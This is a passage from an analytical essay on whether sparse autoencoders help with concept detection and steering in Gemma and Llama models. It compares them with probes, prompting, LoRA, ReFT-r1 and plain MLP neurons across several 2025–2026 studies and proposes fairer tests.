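The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, the group's own method, trains a direction for both tasks. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights.

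| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Choosing the latent with labelled examples nearly closed the gap in detection, so the main problem there was inaccurate descriptions of the latents. But counting words, which ignores the model, worked just as well, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a method has found something inside the model. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues still thought poor descriptions were part of the cause, and suggested repeating the test once better ones were available.

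These results are good evidence against the claim that current SAEs outperform simpler tools on these tasks, but weaker evidence against the claim that SAEs recover the directions a model uses. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a slight advantage, and suggest testing this on models whose features are known. SynthSAEBench offers such a test on synthetic activations. An SAE with the true features and their exact activity would beat the supervised probes there, whereas every SAE design in the original comparison fell well short of the probes.

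### Choosing latents by what they do

The best-known defence of SAEs for steering is that people had picked the wrong latents. A latent can respond to a concept in the input without making the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this difference with an *output score*. They list the 20 words that a latent's direction points to most strongly in the model's vocabulary. Then they strengthen the latent while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and calculate

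output score = P(after) − P(before), with P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the rank of the highest-ranked word on the list among the model's predictions, p is that word's probability, and V is the size of the vocabulary. A latent that responded to the word "primary" scored almost zero, and strengthening it eventually made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair scored 0.81 and produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

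The defence predicts that latents with high output scores will steer better. Arad and colleagues tested this on two Gemma models and found that the steered texts contained about twice as many of the listed words when they kept only latents scoring at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of latents at random made no significant difference, which is a good control. But both measures use the same list of words, so some of the agreement is built in. AxBench's ratings provide a more independent test:

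| Layer of Gemma-2-9B | Published AxBench score | Rerun, all latents | Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered latents with the published scores. Filtering multiplied the score of their own unfiltered rerun by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the total gain appeared before filtering. They suggest that the rerun scored higher than the published results because it used different instructions or because the language model's ratings are unstable.

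Either explanation could also affect the other methods, which they didn't rerun. They conclude that SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, where ReFT-r1's published score is 0.401, but the unfiltered SAEs had already reached 0.387. At layer 20, they put SAEs at 90.7 per cent of the best comparable method. That percentage is consistent with a comparison to LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, and SAEs reach only 87 per cent of that.

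Filtering also narrows the claim that the results support. In a sample of latents from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them. The filtered average leaves out every concept whose latent fails the threshold, whereas the other methods' averages include all the concepts. The evidence therefore supports the claim that SAEs can steer towards some concepts, which can be identified in advance, but not that they can steer towards any concept on the list. Still, this defence led to a prediction that could have failed, and even the smaller gain from filtering supports the defence.

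### Relabelling the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, kept the SAEs and replaced the descriptions. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they looked for a tag that matched the posts on which the latent was often active. They then kept the 50 best matches that passed an output-score threshold.

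With these labels, steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to LoRA's published score on several sites but stayed below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen developed the procedure on layer 32 and kept layer 17 out of all tuning, and steering generally improved in both layers. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the gain came from the new labels. Wu and colleagues had suggested this might happen.

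Jørgensen and Hansen used more instructions and more steering strengths than AxBench did, which could have raised their scores. But they put 100 random latents with the old descriptions through the same procedure, and these scored about as badly as in AxBench. Extra tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. This result also makes the much higher scores in Arad and colleagues' unfiltered rerun more puzzling.

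The comparison with LoRA is less convincing, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original list of concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to write about than many of the old descriptions, and LoRA might have improved too. Comparing SAEs with prompting on the same labels is fairer. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well the answers included the concept, SAEs nearly caught up. The remaining gap was mostly in fluency and following instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled way of damaging the model.

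This need not conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents with labelled examples had no effect on steering. AxBench began with a concept and had to use the best latent available, however poor. Jørgensen and Hansen began with all the latents and kept only the best matches, so they could leave out topics for which the SAE had no good latent.

They also report that they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same approach. Defenders of the approach could blame the SAEs trained for that model, but they would have to say what is wrong with those SAEs and show that fixing it helps. Latent selection matters either way, since *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour are often not the best for steering towards it.

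### Are these the wrong tasks?

Another reply is that SAEs were never meant to beat classifiers. A classifier needs labels for a concept somebody has already thought of, while an SAE might reveal one nobody was looking for. On this view, an SAE, like a clustering method, gives a rough first description of the data that supervised methods can then improve on.

This reply mostly narrows the claim, which no longer includes the idea that SAEs recover the directions a model uses. The narrower claim is compatible with every result on probing and steering. It could still be right, and Kantamneni and colleagues' own work provides some support for it. One latent that responded to ungrammatical text led them to sentences that a standard grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct. Another, which responded to full stops, helped them find a flaw in a dataset for telling AI-written from human text,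 where the AI texts ended in a full stop more often.

They showed that an ordinary classifier could reveal both problems, and concluded that SAEs had no special advantage. But they had already found both problems with SAEs, so they knew what to look for when they used the classifier. A fair test would give the same datasets to people who didn't know about the problems, let some use SAEs and others use simpler tools, and count what each group found.

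A more specific version of the reply is that SAEs should help when the available labels can't separate two concepts. This prediction succeeded in 2024, when Marks and colleagues used SAE features to remove a gender bias from a profession classifier without gender labels. However, deleting certain words from the texts also works well on this task, so the result doesn't yet show that an SAE is necessary.

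### New predictions and a new baseline

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) defend the original claim that SAEs find real features. They propose that language models have basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common in the training data. If so, many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, SAEs trained on different data should share the features common in both datasets, and a large enough SAE should recover both a general feature and its more specific versions. They report that all three predictions hold for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two large embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers.

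Many researchers had expected the opposite, that features would be unstable and split as SAEs grew, so the predictions were risky. In Lakatos's terms, this is a progressive defence. It doesn't address the results on practical tasks, because a stable feature needn't be useful for classification or steering. Stability also doesn't prove that the model uses the features. SAEs trained on a network with random weights might also learn similar features to each other, since such a network preserves much of the structure of its input. Repeating the three tests on randomised versions of the two models would show how much of the stability comes from training.

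Steering results now have to meet a higher standard too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual MLP neurons, which need no extra training, and chose them by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, which is close to the kind of discovery that defenders say SAEs are for.

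If untrained neurons can steer this well, good steering with an SAE is weak evidence that its learned directions are special. To test whether they are, researchers could fix a list of concepts in advance, choose SAE latents and neurons by the same output score, and give both the same number of labelled examples and steering strengths. The results would have to include every concept, even those for which no latent works. If the latents steered better, training the SAE would have helped. If the neurons did equally well, the gains since AxBench probably came from better selection.
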